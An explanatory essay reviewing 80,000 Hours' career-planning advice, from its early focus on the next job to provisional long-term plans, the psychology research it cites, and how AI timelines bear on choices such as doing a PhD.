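# Choosing the next good career step instead of a long-range plan when AI's future is uncertain

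## The early advice: get the next job right and leave the rest open

People usually plan a career by deciding what they want to be doing in ten or twenty years and working out the stages in between. This only works if they can foresee, at least roughly, what that work will be like and whether they will still want to do it. The careers charity 80,000 Hours has long advised people who can foresee neither to put most of their effort into the next step, meaning a job, course or project that usually lasts one to three years and sometimes only months.

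80,000 Hours began in 2011 and takes its name from the number of hours in a typical working life. It offers free research, one-to-one advice and a job board to people who want to work on what it considers the world's most pressing problems. Many of its early readers were students. It has since shifted its focus heavily towards AI. Its website now has a guide to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, and in July 2026 the charity explained why it was increasing the AI focus of its job board. A person's AI timelines are their probabilities for when AGI, or another named level of AI, will arrive. Someone who puts even odds on AGI within five years has good reason to doubt that the world will match what a ten-year plan assumes. But the early advice does not mention AI. It rests on general claims about people and careers, some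 of which psychologists have tested.

Career capital means the skills, connections, credentials and savings that put a person in a better position for later work. 80,000 Hours' *Which jobs put you in the best long-term position?* adds character to the list. Personal fit is how well a person is likely to do in a particular job, compared with others. Option value is the benefit of being able to choose later, with more knowledge.

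A made-up example shows where option value comes from. Suppose a graduate is choosing between two fields, each with an even chance of suiting them well (worth 10) or badly (worth 2). Committing to either field today is worth 6 on average. Starting with a job that leaves both fields open and shows how well each one suits them is worth 8 on average, not counting the value of the job itself, because there is a three-in-four chance that at least one field is worth 10. The extra 2 points are the option value. If the graduate learns nothing about either field from the first job, there is no option value.

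The advice appears in two nearly identical versions of an 80,000 Hours article. The earlier one, *Stop worrying so much about the long-term*, opens with the writer reading coaching applications, many from people anxious to plan the next decade or their whole working life. The later one, *Stop worrying so much about long-term career plans*, changes most of the "I"s to "we". Neither has a named author or a date. A footnote in both gives the date 5 December 2014 for a paper published in January 2013. The writer probably looked up the paper that day, so the text most likely dates from the end of 2014 or later.

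The early advice is that new graduates should ask which job to take now instead of what to do with their lives. The four reasons given are that beginners know too little, plans make people inflexible, the future is hard to predict, and careers no longer require a commitment to one path.

### What beginners do not know, and what a plan shuts out

People at the start of a career know little about the jobs available, and 80,000 Hours adds that it is very hard to tell which ones they will enjoy or be good at before trying them. Exploring should therefore come before planning. This seems right for anything that only experience can teach, especially personal fit. The argument is weaker for facts that a person can look up or ask about, such as how many years a surgeon trains or what share of applicants get in. Not knowing those facts is a reason to do some research now, which is part of planning.

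In its argument about inflexibility, 80,000 Hours accepts that goals help people stay motivated but says research shows they can also narrow focus and inhibit learning. It concludes that long-term plans should stay broad. The article gives no source for this research, which matters because a "goal" can be anything from a monthly sales target to a hope of working in public health by forty. An experiment in which people chasing a target overlooked something else would be evidence about that sort of target, over the length of the experiment. Testing the claim for careers would mean comparing people who held detailed plans with people who held loose ones to see who missed better openings. Without a source, the claim is closer to a sensible warning than a research finding, though it is plausible and keeping plans broad has little downside.

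### How well people predict their own change

80,000 Hours argues that nobody can say which opportunities will be open to them in five years, a reason it calls "the kicker". By then the world will have changed, and so will people's values, preferences and the causes they care about. As evidence that people change, it cites *The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013), which it also wrote up separately in *We change more than we expect*.

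The three psychologists surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. They recruited most of them through the website of a French television programme about happiness, and about four in five were women. In the main personality study, 7,519 adults described themselves on a ten-item questionnaire. The psychologists then randomly assigned them to fill it in again either as they would have ten years earlier or as they expected to ten years later. They compared, for example, the change 30-year-olds expected over the next decade with the change 40-year-olds remembered from the last one. The expected change was smaller, by about the same amount at every age.

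Quoidbach and colleagues found the same gap in values among 2,717 people and in preferences among 7,130. People in the preferences study said whether their best friend and their favourite music, food, holiday and hobby had changed or would change. A last study measured the gap in money. One group offered an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, while another offered an average of $80 to see their favourite band from ten years ago in the coming week.

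Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, written for the British Psychological Society, pointed out that the study hadn't followed anyone for ten years to check their predictions, so people may have exaggerated how much they had changed in the past. Quoidbach and colleagues had a partial answer. They used a separate American survey that had measured the personalities of 3,808 adults twice, about ten years apart. The two sets of scores agreed at 0.52, where 1 means no change. In their own sample, agreement was 0.51 between present and remembered personality and 0.65 between present and predicted personality. On these figures, people seem to remember past change about accurately but predict too little future change. Jarrett also objected to the concert comparison, because people looking back may have heard the band's later albums or already seen it often enough.

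The check is imperfect because the two surveys used different questionnaires in different countries. Anyone who answers a questionnaire twice, years apart, will also answer a little differently simply because people are inconsistent, and that difference counts as change. A prediction made minutes after a self-description contains much less of this noise.

A second objection, which the writer David Berreby passed on from the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg, is that people can expect some of their tastes to change without being able to predict which ones. Suppose each of a person's five favourites has a 40% chance of changing within ten years. The best guess for each one is "the same", so a sensible forecaster gives that answer all five times. Yet on average two of the five will change, and the chance that none does is only about 8%.

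The supplement to the original paper gives this objection some support. Participants answered the preference questions on a four-point scale, from certainly the same to certainly different. The standardised effect was 0.06 on that scale and 0.19 after the researchers collapsed the answers into "same" or "different", so much of the apparent illusion about preferences may come from how they grouped the answers. But the objection cannot explain why the gap remained when Quoidbach and colleagues asked 1,163 people how much they had changed, or would change, "as a person".

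Later researchers did follow people over time. Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky (2017), in *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change*, tracked 155 American students for a year and 203 graduating students for four months. These are the kind of people who write to a careers charity. On average, the students changed more than they had predicted and, contrary to the memory objection, more than they later remembered. The change that young adults fail to foresee seems to be mostly decline. Students whose personality scores got worse over the year fell by an average of about 12 points on a 100-point scale, but had predicted a rise of nearly 4. Those who improved had expected to, though by somewhat less than they did.

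Molouki and colleagues found the underestimate on every measure except a ten-item personality questionnaire. Answers to that questionnaire were much steadier over two weeks than answers to the five-item version, which did show the effect. We would expect this if random inconsistency were inflating the "actual" change. This is a single exception in a small study, but it suggests that the true gap is smaller than the headline figures.

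Researchers disagree about whether people underestimate how much their life satisfaction will change. Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?*, used three waves of the same American survey, with 2,390 adults, and concluded that most people either predicted accurately or expected too much change. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, reanalysed the data and concluded the reverse. They objected that Harris and Busseri had relied on averages, which can stay the same even when every individual changes. Harris and Busseri's count of individuals is consistent with both conclusions, since 37.7% were accurate, 26.4% expected too much change and 35.9% expected too little. Most people did not underestimate the change, but those who were wrong were more likely to underestimate it than to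 overestimate it. The reanalysis found a gap that was statistically solid but small, with a coefficient of 0.15 for answers on a scale from 0 to 10.

The study closest to careers, *Work Motivations, Public Service, and the End of History Illusion* (Van Ryzin, 2013), applied the original design to 220 public service professionals. They expected what they wanted from work to change much less than others remembered it changing. They underestimated how much helping others and, especially, working independently would come to matter, and overestimated how much income would. Like the first study, this one relies on memory, and its sample is modest.

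None of this research followed anyone's career plan, but it makes it likely that people somewhat underestimate how much they will change. Nobody has established by how much. Some forecasts of stability may be correct. In *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits*, adults aged 18 to 40 expected no further change in their openness to experience, which matches how that trait usually develops. Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, combined eight long-running surveys covering 166,971 people and found that traits change about as much over a lifetime as life satisfaction or self-esteem does, contrary to what the American public believes. Average personality still changes slowly. Even conscientiousness, the trait that changed most in total, shifted by only about a quarter of a standard deviation per decade,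 though individuals can change much more than the average.

The research supports making a plan that allows for a change in what you value. If Van Ryzin is right, people misjudge their future values in a consistent direction, and a person who knows the direction can plan around it, for instance by giving less weight to salary and more to independence than feels natural at 22. The research does not show that planning is a waste of time, which is roughly what 80,000 Hours concludes from it in warning that any plan made now is likely to be overturned.

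### Careers without a ladder

The remaining reason is that people no longer have to commit to one path. 80,000 Hours argues that most people do several types of work over their lives and that few employers expect lifelong loyalty, with exceptions such as medicine and academia. It cites a 2010 textbook of work psychology, which describes more short-term contracts, faster change in the skills employers want, and a decline in careers that advance predictably within one organisation. It also cites *The Handbook of Career Advising* (2009), which recommends that advisers accept uncertainty as unavoidable and encourage "planned happenstance", an approach to career counselling that treats chance events as a normal part of working life and teaches people to make useful ones more likely and act on them.

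That is evidence only of what the profession recommends. 80,000 Hours cites no study showing that people who follow the recommendation do better than people who plan. The approach also involves some planning, as the word "planned" suggests, because people have to decide which meetings to attend and which skills to learn before the lucky accident can happen.

The trend towards flexible careers also both weakens and strengthens the case for long-range planning. If people can change track easily, a wrong first job does less harm, and there is less need to get the whole sequence right at the start. But employers with fixed career ladders used to do much of the long-range thinking for their staff, and without those ladders people have to do it themselves.

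### When the far future decides the next step

The early advice still included some long-term thinking. 80,000 Hours says that people right at the start of their careers can probably get by on good next steps alone, as long as each step builds career capital and teaches them something. It advises most others to consider the long term too, and sees some truth in the saying that a bad plan is better than no plan. It recommends having a vision, which is a broad, revisable idea of where a person is heading over the next two to ten years, in terms of problems and types of role. The vision gives direction and motivation, and it can grow more detailed with age.

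Some next steps can't be chosen well without a long-term vision. Whether to go to medical school depends mainly on whether the applicant wants to be a doctor in the long run, since the training takes years and much of its value depends on staying in medicine. 80,000 Hours is happy for people to think decades ahead in such a case, because the thinking bears on a real decision. By the same test, a graduate choosing between two general office jobs, either of which could lead almost anywhere, gains little by working out what they want at fifty.

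It is less clear how far the exception extends. The test relies on people noticing when a choice depends on the distant future, which is unusually easy with medical school because the name makes the intended career obvious. Other careers also need years of specialised preparation, but the early choices that lead to them, such as which subject to study or which city to move to, can look like ordinary next steps. Someone who has got out of the habit of looking ahead may not notice that these choices affect which careers they can enter later. 80,000 Hours' *How useful are longer-term career plans?* names two main mistakes, an overly rigid plan and "no long-term plans at all", and says the charity sees both in its advising.

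## The correction: a provisional long-term plan and a carefully chosen next step

80,000 Hours came to think that it had helped to cause one of these mistakes. Its advisors sometimes met people whose whole plan was to build career capital of any kind, and it admitted in the same article that its early content had perhaps "hammered home" the advice not to worry about the long term. It now held that having no long-term plan is usually a mistake, even if the plan can only be vague and tentative. The article probably dates from 2020. A banner on it announces a new planning process, which readers were discussing by 3 December of that year under *A new, cause-general career planning process*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

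The change of mind had started with career capital. In the entry for the end of 2017 in *Our mistakes*, its public list of errors, 80,000 Hours admits that it put too much emphasis on flexibility. Some of its keenest readers were aiming for consulting, software engineering or tech start-ups, which it thought were rarely the best start for people who wanted to work on its top problems. It had encouraged them by putting consulting and tech entrepreneurship at the top of a ranking of careers. The charity planned to publish a clarification in January 2018, but a year later it had drafted two articles and published neither. It substantially changed its advice on career capital in the second edition of its career guide, published in 2023.

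The correction may not apply to undergraduates, people in their first job or two, people who have only just started thinking about which global problems matter most, or anyone who has to decide quickly. The early advice was mainly for new graduates, so much of its original audience could keep following it. It mostly misled people who kept choosing one flexible job after another.

### Skills that people rarely pick up by accident

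Transferable career capital, such as management skills, is useful in almost any career. Specialised career capital, such as knowledge of synthetic biology or a network of people who work on AI policy, is very useful in a few careers but not much use elsewhere. 80,000 Hours argues that the jobs that do the most good usually need some specialised capital. These jobs also tend to be in unusual fields, so someone who moves from one decent opening to the next is unlikely to end up qualified for them. Someone with even a rough direction can often get the right experience without giving up much, for instance by choosing one internship over another.

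Some fields also reward years of focus. 80,000 Hours thinks it plausible that most of the impact in academic research, entrepreneurship and politics comes from people near the top, who usually took a long time to get there. Academia is especially unforgiving. Admissions committees for top PhD programmes may take early work elsewhere as a sign that an applicant isn't serious, and the chance of tenure depends heavily on how many good papers someone has published by the end of their postdoc, compared with their peers. 80,000 Hours adds in *How to generate ideas for longer-term paths* that most people are most productive between 40 and 50, after decades of building career capital.

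All of this applies to people who want their careers to have an impact. 80,000 Hours accepts that people who mainly want to limit their personal risk can simply build transferable skills, which should get them a fairly good job. So the early advice could be right for someone who wants secure and pleasant work but wrong for someone who wants to prevent pandemics.

The argument also depends on people guessing their direction reasonably well, though they don't always need to be confident. Suppose specialised training is worth 10 to someone who stays in the field and 2 to someone who leaves, while general training is worth 5 either way. Specialising is the better choice if the chance of staying is above three in eight. If general training were worth 8, that threshold would rise to three in four. These numbers are invented, and 80,000 Hours offers no estimates of its own, so its argument doesn't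 show how specialised any particular person should be. If people underestimate how much they will change, they will also tend to overestimate their chance of staying.

The charity says that people under about 28 can reasonably spend less effort on long-term planning, but also that being under 35 is an extra reason to plan, because career capital has longer to compound. Both can be true because young people have the most to gain from a good direction but know the least about which direction is good. That is a reason to spend the first few years finding out.

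### Why most of the effort still goes into the next step

80,000 Hours argues for making long-term plans but advises people to spend more time finding and comparing next steps. Its main reason is that jobs within one path can differ more than the paths do on average. AI policy might be a slightly better path than AI safety engineering for someone, but the quality of the manager, team and organisation could easily matter more, and nobody can know those in advance.

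In another invented example, getting a second offer is worth more than choosing the better path. Suppose the values of jobs on one path are spread evenly from 2 to 10, and those on another from 1 to 9, so the first path is better by 1 point on average. A person with one offer on the first path can expect a job worth 6, while a person who takes the better of two offers on the second can expect about 6.3.

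80,000 Hours concludes that people should apply for a lot of jobs. Its advisors often meet people agonising over several options when applying would have shown them that some were never available. This is believable, but the charity gives no figures for how much jobs vary within and between paths, and the example only works if applicants can tell which offer is better.

They also have to get the offers. Someone with no background in biosecurity is unlikely to have two biosecurity jobs to choose between. A long-term plan and a focus on the next step therefore complement each other, because pursuing a direction for several years affects which jobs a person can get, and a thorough search then affects which of those jobs they end up in.

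### Treating the plan as a hypothesis

80,000 Hours recommends writing down hypotheses about which global problems to work on and in what kind of role. The hypotheses should be narrow enough to help with choosing a next step and broad enough to survive ordinary changes in circumstances. Its examples include becoming a nuclear policy expert who looks for chances to improve policy, and managing operations for organisations that promote new climate technologies. It warns against aiming for a specific position ten years away, because too much of the outcome is outside the person's control.

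A hypothesis is only useful if something could show that it is wrong. 80,000 Hours' *Career planning template* has people rank their uncertainties by how easy each is to resolve and how much the answer would change the plan, then consider how they are most likely to be mistaken. They start with the easiest checks, such as reading about a career or talking to someone in it, and only then try a project or apply for jobs. They can stop investigating once their best guesses about the next step stop changing much.

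Some next steps are good tests of a long-term plan. A person who hopes to become a biotech researcher will probably need a PhD, so applying for one shows fairly quickly whether the plan is realistic. 80,000 Hours also points out that people usually discover quite soon when an ambitious path isn't working and can leave it, but they can stay for decades on one that does work. That makes it worth trying a path that will probably fail, provided the person could recover from failing.

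Tests like these are better at checking personal fit than whether the work matters. Two happy years in nuclear policy are good evidence that someone suits the field, but weak evidence that it was the most important thing for them to work on. The results can also mislead about fit, since a strong applicant may be rejected in a year with few places.

### The method in the 2026 guide

Benjamin Todd, who cofounded 80,000 Hours, wrote its 2026 career guide. The chapter on planning, 80,000 Hours' *How to make your career plan*, turns these ideas into a procedure. It starts with three career stages, each with its own priority:

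- **Explore.** People who are deeply unsure what to do should learn about promising paths and try them out until they have a reasonable guess. This is most common between 18 and 24, though an older person who wants to change track might return to it for a year or two.
- **Build.** People with a path in mind should gain the career capital that will move them along it fastest, ideally with some backup options. This is most common between 24 and 34.
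- **Deploy.** People with enough career capital should use it on important problems and to bargain for a job that suits them. This is most common from 34, but a younger person might do it after finding an unusually good opening.

Next comes the vision, which Todd defines as one to five global problems and one to three types of role. It can look only 2 to 5 years ahead, whereas the article from around 2020 had people looking 5 to 25 years ahead. Todd also says people who are extremely uncertain can skip the vision and take steps that build career capital, teach them what suits them and do a little more good each time. This is close to the early advice, which remains as a fallback for people who can't yet name a direction.

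People then look for next steps in two ways. Working backwards means starting from the vision and asking people in the field how someone with your background could get there fastest. Todd also suggests studying people who advanced unusually quickly. This will produce useful ideas, but some of those people were lucky, and those who did the same things and didn't advance are harder to find. Working forwards means starting from what is available now, such as a fast-growing field, an unusual opening or a project that is going better than expected. Someone who thinks pandemic policy is more important than nuclear policy might still do better to take a nuclear policy job with an excellent mentor.

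Todd's main example is Megan Cansfield, who took a degree in Chinese studies at the University of Michigan and then went to the Yenching Academy in Beijing. A classmate there told her about 80,000 Hours, and she decided to work on risks involving both AI and conflict between great powers. She had done some academic research but doubted that more of it would have much impact, so she first explored jobs in government, national security and international organisations. She wanted to become an expert in relations between several countries at once and eventually advise the main players on international AI agreements.

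Working backwards, Cansfield looked at the usual ways into policy, including think tank internships and fellowships. Working forwards, she noticed that living in Beijing gave her options most applicants lacked. She saw an advertisement for a job analysing Chinese social media at the US embassy, and getting that job became her way into policy. A long-term plan written in Michigan would hardly have included it, but without a direction she might not have seen why it was worth taking.

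She also had an A/B/Z plan, an idea Todd takes from *The Startup of You* by LinkedIn's founder Reid Hoffman. Plan A is the preferred route, Plan B is a set of nearby alternatives, and Plan Z is a temporary fallback if both fail. Cansfield's Plan A was to work her way up in the US government, ideally through a Washington think tank or an international affairs publication. Her Plan B was strategic consulting focused on China or Asia, or another job in national security or the public sector. These suited her less well, but there were more of them. Her Plan Z was to return to corporate investigations, where she had experience and where work tends to increase in a recession.

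In 2024 Cansfield advised the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency on working with other countries and NGOs, and in 2025 she won a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank. Her story illustrates the method but is weak evidence that it works. 80,000 Hours chose the story for its own guide, there is no comparison case, and because Plan A went well, we can't tell whether Plan B or Plan Z would have worked.

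The last part of the method is to set a date for reviewing the plan, usually 6 to 24 months away. People can instead tie the review to a piece of news. For example, an academic might decide to reconsider the career if they haven't published a certain number of papers by a certain date. At the review, people ask what they have learned since the last one and whether it changes anything. If they have learned nothing important, they can probably carry on. But Todd also says that if the alternatives look "maybe better", it is likely time to switch. This is sensible advice for people who stay in jobs out of habit, but it could be bad advice in a field that rewards years of focus, because someone who switches whenever a review turns up a promising alternative will never accumulate those years.

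### Against keeping your options open

Holding plans loosely is different from keeping every option open, which Todd explicitly rejects. People who say they are keeping their options open usually mean taking a generally prestigious job, such as consulting, and hoping to work out what they want later. Todd argues that this easily becomes an excuse not to think about what they want. They end up with average, general-purpose career capital when they could have advanced much faster towards something better, and they tend to stay longer than they intended.

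Option value supports part of this, since keeping options open is useful only if a person learns something in the meantime. A graduate who spends two years advising retailers may still be free to enter biosecurity, but will have learned almost nothing about whether they would be good at it. They could learn more from a short biosecurity project, even if it looked worse on a CV.

Todd instead recommends choosing a priority and pursuing it ambitiously. People who don't know what they want should actively explore. Those who are still very unsure and can't explore further should build the best transferable career capital they can find, perhaps by joining a start-up or doing something unorthodox that they might excel at. In practice, this can be hard to distinguish from keeping options open, since consulting also builds transferable skills. The difference is mostly whether the person is learning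 quickly and chose the job for that reason. Todd gives no data on how former consultants do compared with people who took a more direct route. For some people, a well-paid job with a respected employer will be the best available way to build transferable career capital.

### How far the guide answers an old criticism

In *Towards Better EA Career Advice* (2018), the forum user lexande complained that 80,000 Hours was contradicting itself. The charity advised readers of its career guide to build broad, flexible skills because the most important opportunities would be hard to predict. But in its 2017 annual report, which few new readers would find, it recommended narrow skills for the problems that seemed most important at the time. The charity apologised and added a note to the old page. The complaint overstated the conflict a little, because the report still recommended flexible skills to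 people who were very uncertain what to aim for. Still, anyone who read only the guide would have received advice that the charity no longer believed.

The 2026 guide largely fixes this. It includes both kinds of career capital and explains when each should come first. Readers still have to judge how uncertain they are, and those who misjudge it will prioritize the wrong kind.

The other complaint, from lexande, was that the site gave almost no concrete help with making a backup plan, even though most people who aimed for the highly competitive jobs the charity recommended would end up needing one. The charity pointed to its planning tool, with the options of moving back in with parents and working at a deli, sleeping on a friend's sofa while living on savings, or tutoring. lexande replied that many people don't have such parents, friends or savings, and that the deli might not hire them.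 The charity said it doubted that advice on getting a deli job was what its readers needed most.

Todd's examples of a Plan Z have barely changed, and include sleeping on a friend's sofa while working in a café, living on savings, returning to a previous employer, moving back into the family home and teaching English in Asia. The useful addition is advice to ask whether your Plan Z is acceptable to you and, if it isn't, to change Plan A so that you build a safety net first. That gives people without savings or a place to stay a way to start. Cansfield's fallback was also better than most of the listed ones, because it was in a field where she had already worked. But this only partly answers the criticism about backup plans, because there is still no information about how often such fallbacks work or how long people need them, which lexande wanted before taking a serious risk.

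### Outcome data

80,000 Hours has published a lot of data about its effects, but none of it tests whether people do better with a provisional long-term plan and a carefully chosen next step. Its early measure was the number of people who changed their plans, which doesn't show whether the new plans were better than the old ones. *Plan change analysis and cost effectiveness* (2014) reported 107 significant changes by December 2013, where "significant" meant a shift of 20% in someone's plans that was plausibly due to the charity.

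Even the claim to have caused the changes was too strong. In 2019 Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at the funder Coefficient Giving, asked people behind some of the most valuable changes in the previous year's review what would have happened without 80,000 Hours. Some described a much smaller role for the charity than it had claimed. Cotra estimated that the review had credited 80,000 Hours with twice its actual impact on the changes it tracked, and the charity called this the most important mistake it found that year.

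In more recent figures from 80,000 Hours, people who had advising calls in 2024 rated the calls' usefulness at 6.03 out of 7 on average. Its *Half-year update*, covering the second half of 2025, reported about 181 new placements through its job board, which the charity learned of mainly by surveying 91 organisations. These figures suggest that people like the calls and that the job board fills jobs. They don't show that provisional planning works better than rigid planning, because someone with a rigid twenty-year plan could have used both services.

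The closest thing to an experiment comes from Animal Advocacy Careers, another charity, which helps people into careers protecting animals. Its paper *Evidence from two studies of EA careers advice interventions* reports two randomised trials. One offered 68 of 134 applicants a single advising call, similar in style to 80,000 Hours' calls. The other offered 161 of 321 applicants a nine-week online course that ended with help making a career plan, in some cases using 80,000 Hours' materials. Both compared advice with no advice. To test the planning method itself, researchers would have to give some people this method and others a different one, then follow their careers for several years.

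After six months, Animal Advocacy Careers found tentative signs that both services had helped, though neither seemed to change people's attitudes. But more people in the control groups than in the advised groups skipped the final survey, which could explain the differences. The research organisation Rethink Priorities reanalysed the data and found effects of similar size, but none was statistically significant. Animal Advocacy Careers also compared people's jobs on LinkedIn 7.5 to 13 months after they applied, which did not depend on survey answers. The results looked promising, but staff had to judge subjectively which job changes counted as progress, and most people had probably not had time to put a new plan into practice.

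## How AI timelines entered the argument: act now or build skills first

Todd's guide expects most people to spend roughly the years from 24 to 34 building career capital, which is a poor use of a decade if AGI arrives before they can benefit from it. In March 2023, Alex Lawsen, then an advisor at 80,000 Hours, addressed a common version of this worry, that short AI timelines rule out a PhD. *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* (Lawsen, 2023) argues that they mostly don't, because people vary so much in how well a particular PhD suits them that personal fit should usually decide the matter.

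### A sum from early 2023

Lawsen started from a forecast on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions. The median date for AGI was then July 2027, meaning the forecasters thought AGI was as likely to come after that date as before it. They gave a 41% chance that it would come after January 2029, then about six years away, and a 9% chance that it had already arrived under the question's definition.

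If work done after AGI is worthless, we can leave out the 9% chance that AGI has already arrived, because no choice matters in that case. Of the remaining 91 percentage points, 41 fall after the six years are up. A six-year delay therefore leaves a career with 41/91, or 45%, of its value, so it is worthwhile only if it makes the person's later work slightly more than twice as valuable.

The forecast is now out of date, but anyone can redo the calculation with a newer one. If only 20% of the value survives the delay, later work has to be five times as valuable to make up for it. A PhD could plausibly double someone's usefulness as a researcher, but a fivefold gain is less plausible, except in careers that require a PhD. So the title of Lawsen's post was reasonable for someone who accepted the forecasts of early 2023, but it is less reasonable for someone who expects AGI much sooner.

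The sum also makes delay look better than it is, because it includes the chance of finishing the PhD before AGI but leaves out how many working years remain after that. If AGI comes in 2033, someone who started work in 2023 gets ten years and someone who started in 2029 gets four, but the sum subtracts nothing for the six lost years.

Lawsen had several replies to the idea that a PhD is simply a delay. PhD students do research, and some of it is valuable. People who skip the PhD spend their first years learning the basics anyway, so a PhD mostly replaces the most junior years of a career. Work after AGI probably isn't worthless, especially if AGI is defined loosely. These points all favor a PhD, but nobody has worked out whether they outweigh the lost years.

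Lawsen also thought short timelines count against a PhD in some ways. AGI is more likely to come soon if companies can reach it by scaling up their current methods, and it is harder to work on the most advanced models at a university than at a company. Many careers don't require a PhD, so Lawsen thought it looked like a mistake to begin one without first checking whether you could start the career without it.

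Tristan Cook, commenting on the post, agreed about personal fit but not about the conclusion. Forecast dates for AGI had moved closer over the previous few years, so Cook thought that fewer people should probably be doing PhDs, and suggested treating this as a higher bar for personal fit. Lawsen doubted that a community should decide what share of its members should do each thing and then fill the places, but Cook's point doesn't depend on central planning. If a PhD must now triple someone's later impact to be worthwhile, instead of doubling it, some people who should have done one before no longer should, and each of them can work that out alone.

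### The likeliest year and the most useful year

In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, Lawsen argued that the year AGI is most likely to arrive need not be the year a particular person can help most. Suppose someone sees a 50% chance of AGI within ten years and a 50% chance of it in the twenty years after that. If they spend the first ten years training and achieve nothing in that time, they give up the chance to help if AGI arrives early. Training is still the better choice if it would make them more than twice as useful in the later period. And if they would need five years to become any use at all, the chance of AGI within five years shouldn't affect their decision, because they couldn't help in that case either way.

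Lawsen thought that timelines had to be extremely short before people should stop building skills and do whatever helps soonest. With ten years left before AGI, it could make sense to spend seven or eight of them preparing. This view relies partly on Lawsen's belief that most useful alignment work (research into making AI systems do what people intend) will happen shortly before AGI, when researchers know what it will look like. Lawsen acknowledged that this belief is controversial. Anyone who thinks the important research has to start early should be much less willing to wait.

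Sometimes people don't have to choose between acting now and building skills. Someone with an offer of the job they most want in the long run should take it, because doing a job is often the best training for it. Lawsen was more worried about people who turn down good training for something that suits them badly but might help a little sooner. Some promising researchers were organising community groups and not enjoying it. Some new graduates were trying to teach themselves research, with little feedback and little to show a future employer.

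### The case for urgency

The 45% calculation gives every year of work before AGI the same value. Todd's main objection, in a reply to Lawsen's post, was that an extra person usually achieves more when a problem is neglected, meaning that little money and effort already goes into it. He estimated that the AI safety field was growing by at least 40% a year, and would still be growing by 10–20% or more when the danger arrived. An extra year of work in 2023 might then be worth 3 to 10 times as much as one ten years later.

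Growth of 10–20% a year compounds to between 2.6 and 6.2 times over a decade. The top of Todd's range therefore requires average growth of about 26%, which is plausible for a field that starts at 40% and slows down. Todd also argued that some research has to happen in sequence, so a hundred people working for one year will achieve much less than ten people working for ten years.

Todd therefore suggested that people who gave equal chances to short, medium and long timelines might do best to put 70% of their effort into short timelines and 15% into each of the other two. This split is more useful to a whole field than to an individual, who can't easily divide a career that way and still has to decide which timeline to focus on.

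Lawsen replied that neglectedness matters less for some individuals than for the field. Most newcomers to AI safety had been junior and needed direction, so an experienced research lead could become more valuable as the field grew. Someone who might make an unusually good manager or mentor therefore has a reason to spend years becoming one. Todd agreed that some work becomes more valuable closer to AGI, but neither estimated how the two effects balance.

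They also discussed what happens when people change their minds. Lawsen noted that it is easier to drop out of a PhD than to drop into one, which favours starting. But there is also a reason to act as if timelines are short, because people who learn that AGI is further off still have time to go back and train. If they learn that timelines are short because AGI has arrived, it is too late to do anything about it.

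In 2025, 80,000 Hours decided to concentrate on AGI, which it thought companies could plausibly develop by 2030. It had ranked AI as its top problem since 2016, and would now do little or no research on careers unrelated to AI. It also suggested that people working on any problem consider whether their plans should produce results sooner. One commenter was sad to lose an adviser for people with other priorities, and pointed out that if AGI was five years away, experts on nuclear risk needed to do their best work right away too.

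### A student's calculation

In 2026, a first-year university student posted a calculation on the Effective Altruism Forum that favoured building skills. The student compared two options. Sprinting meant learning machine learning full-time and trying to contribute to alignment as soon as possible. Investing meant staying at university, building foundations and perhaps helping the field to grow. The student gave short and medium timelines equal chances and made up a score for each outcome:

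| | Short timelines | Medium timelines | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Invest | 0 | 50 | 25 |

Investing wins easily, and still wins by 10 to 4.4 if the chance of short timelines is 80%. Sprinting is the better choice only if that chance is above about 91%, because it gains 5 points if timelines are short but loses 48 if they are medium. The student thought it would be worrying for anyone to be that confident about something so uncertain.

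Nearly all of this comes from the score of 50, which means that if timelines are medium, investing makes the student 25 times as useful as sprinting would. The threshold falls to about 62% if that score is 10, and to about 38% if it is 5. With a score of 5, someone who thinks the two timelines are equally likely should sprint.

The score of 2 also matters. The student assumed that a sprinter would use up their savings and never build deep foundations. But if Lawsen is right that doing a job is often the best training for it, a sprinter who finds a good job could be quite useful by the time AGI arrives on medium timelines. If we raise the 2 to 6 and keep the score for investing at 10, the threshold is only 44%. The calculation helps show which guesses matter, but students need some evidence for the scores before they can use it to decide whether to stay at university. They could get some by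 asking people a few years ahead on each path what they have achieved.

### Finding the best year to aim for

Todd set out three scenarios in an interview with 80,000 Hours in May 2026. In the first, the leading AI companies are right that they will automate AI research within a couple of years. AI then speeds up its own development, and AGI arrives between about 2028 and 2030. In the second, the companies are somewhat too optimistic and automated AI research arrives in the early 2030s, perhaps because the supply of computing power grows more slowly. In the third, current methods stop improving, more computing power becomes too expensive, and progress stalls, possibly for decades. Todd said that month on The Cognitive Revolution podcast (*Your Biggest Lever*) that the third scenario seemed increasingly unlikely, and forecasts from late 2026 support this view.

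Some people argue that everyone should plan for the first scenario because the world would be least prepared for it, so each person's work would have more leverage. They add that if AGI turned out to be further away, people could probably still change their plans. Todd gave the counterexample of a student who might not graduate before 2029. Someone who has spent ten years rising to an influential position in government might be able to help 10 or even 100 times as much as a new graduate. Because ability rises over time while leverage falls, Todd concluded that people should aim somewhat later than the shortest scenario, for the year when the two cross.

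The idea is right, but the year in which two lines cross on a graph depends on the units. The relevant quantity is ability multiplied by leverage and by the chance that AGI hasn't arrived yet. Waiting another year is worthwhile as long as ability grows fast enough to offset the fall in leverage and in that chance.

For example, suppose leverage falls by 10% a year and there is an 11% chance each year that AGI arrives. The product of leverage and the chance of being in time then falls by about 20% a year. If a person's ability grows by 30% a year, waiting a year multiplies their expected impact by 1.3 × 0.8 = 1.04, so waiting is slightly better. If it grows by 20%, the multiplier is 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, so acting now is better. The two options are equal at 25% growth. Most people learn fastest at the start, so someone whose ability grew by 40% in the first year, 30% in the second and 20% in the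 third would do best to act at the end of the second year.

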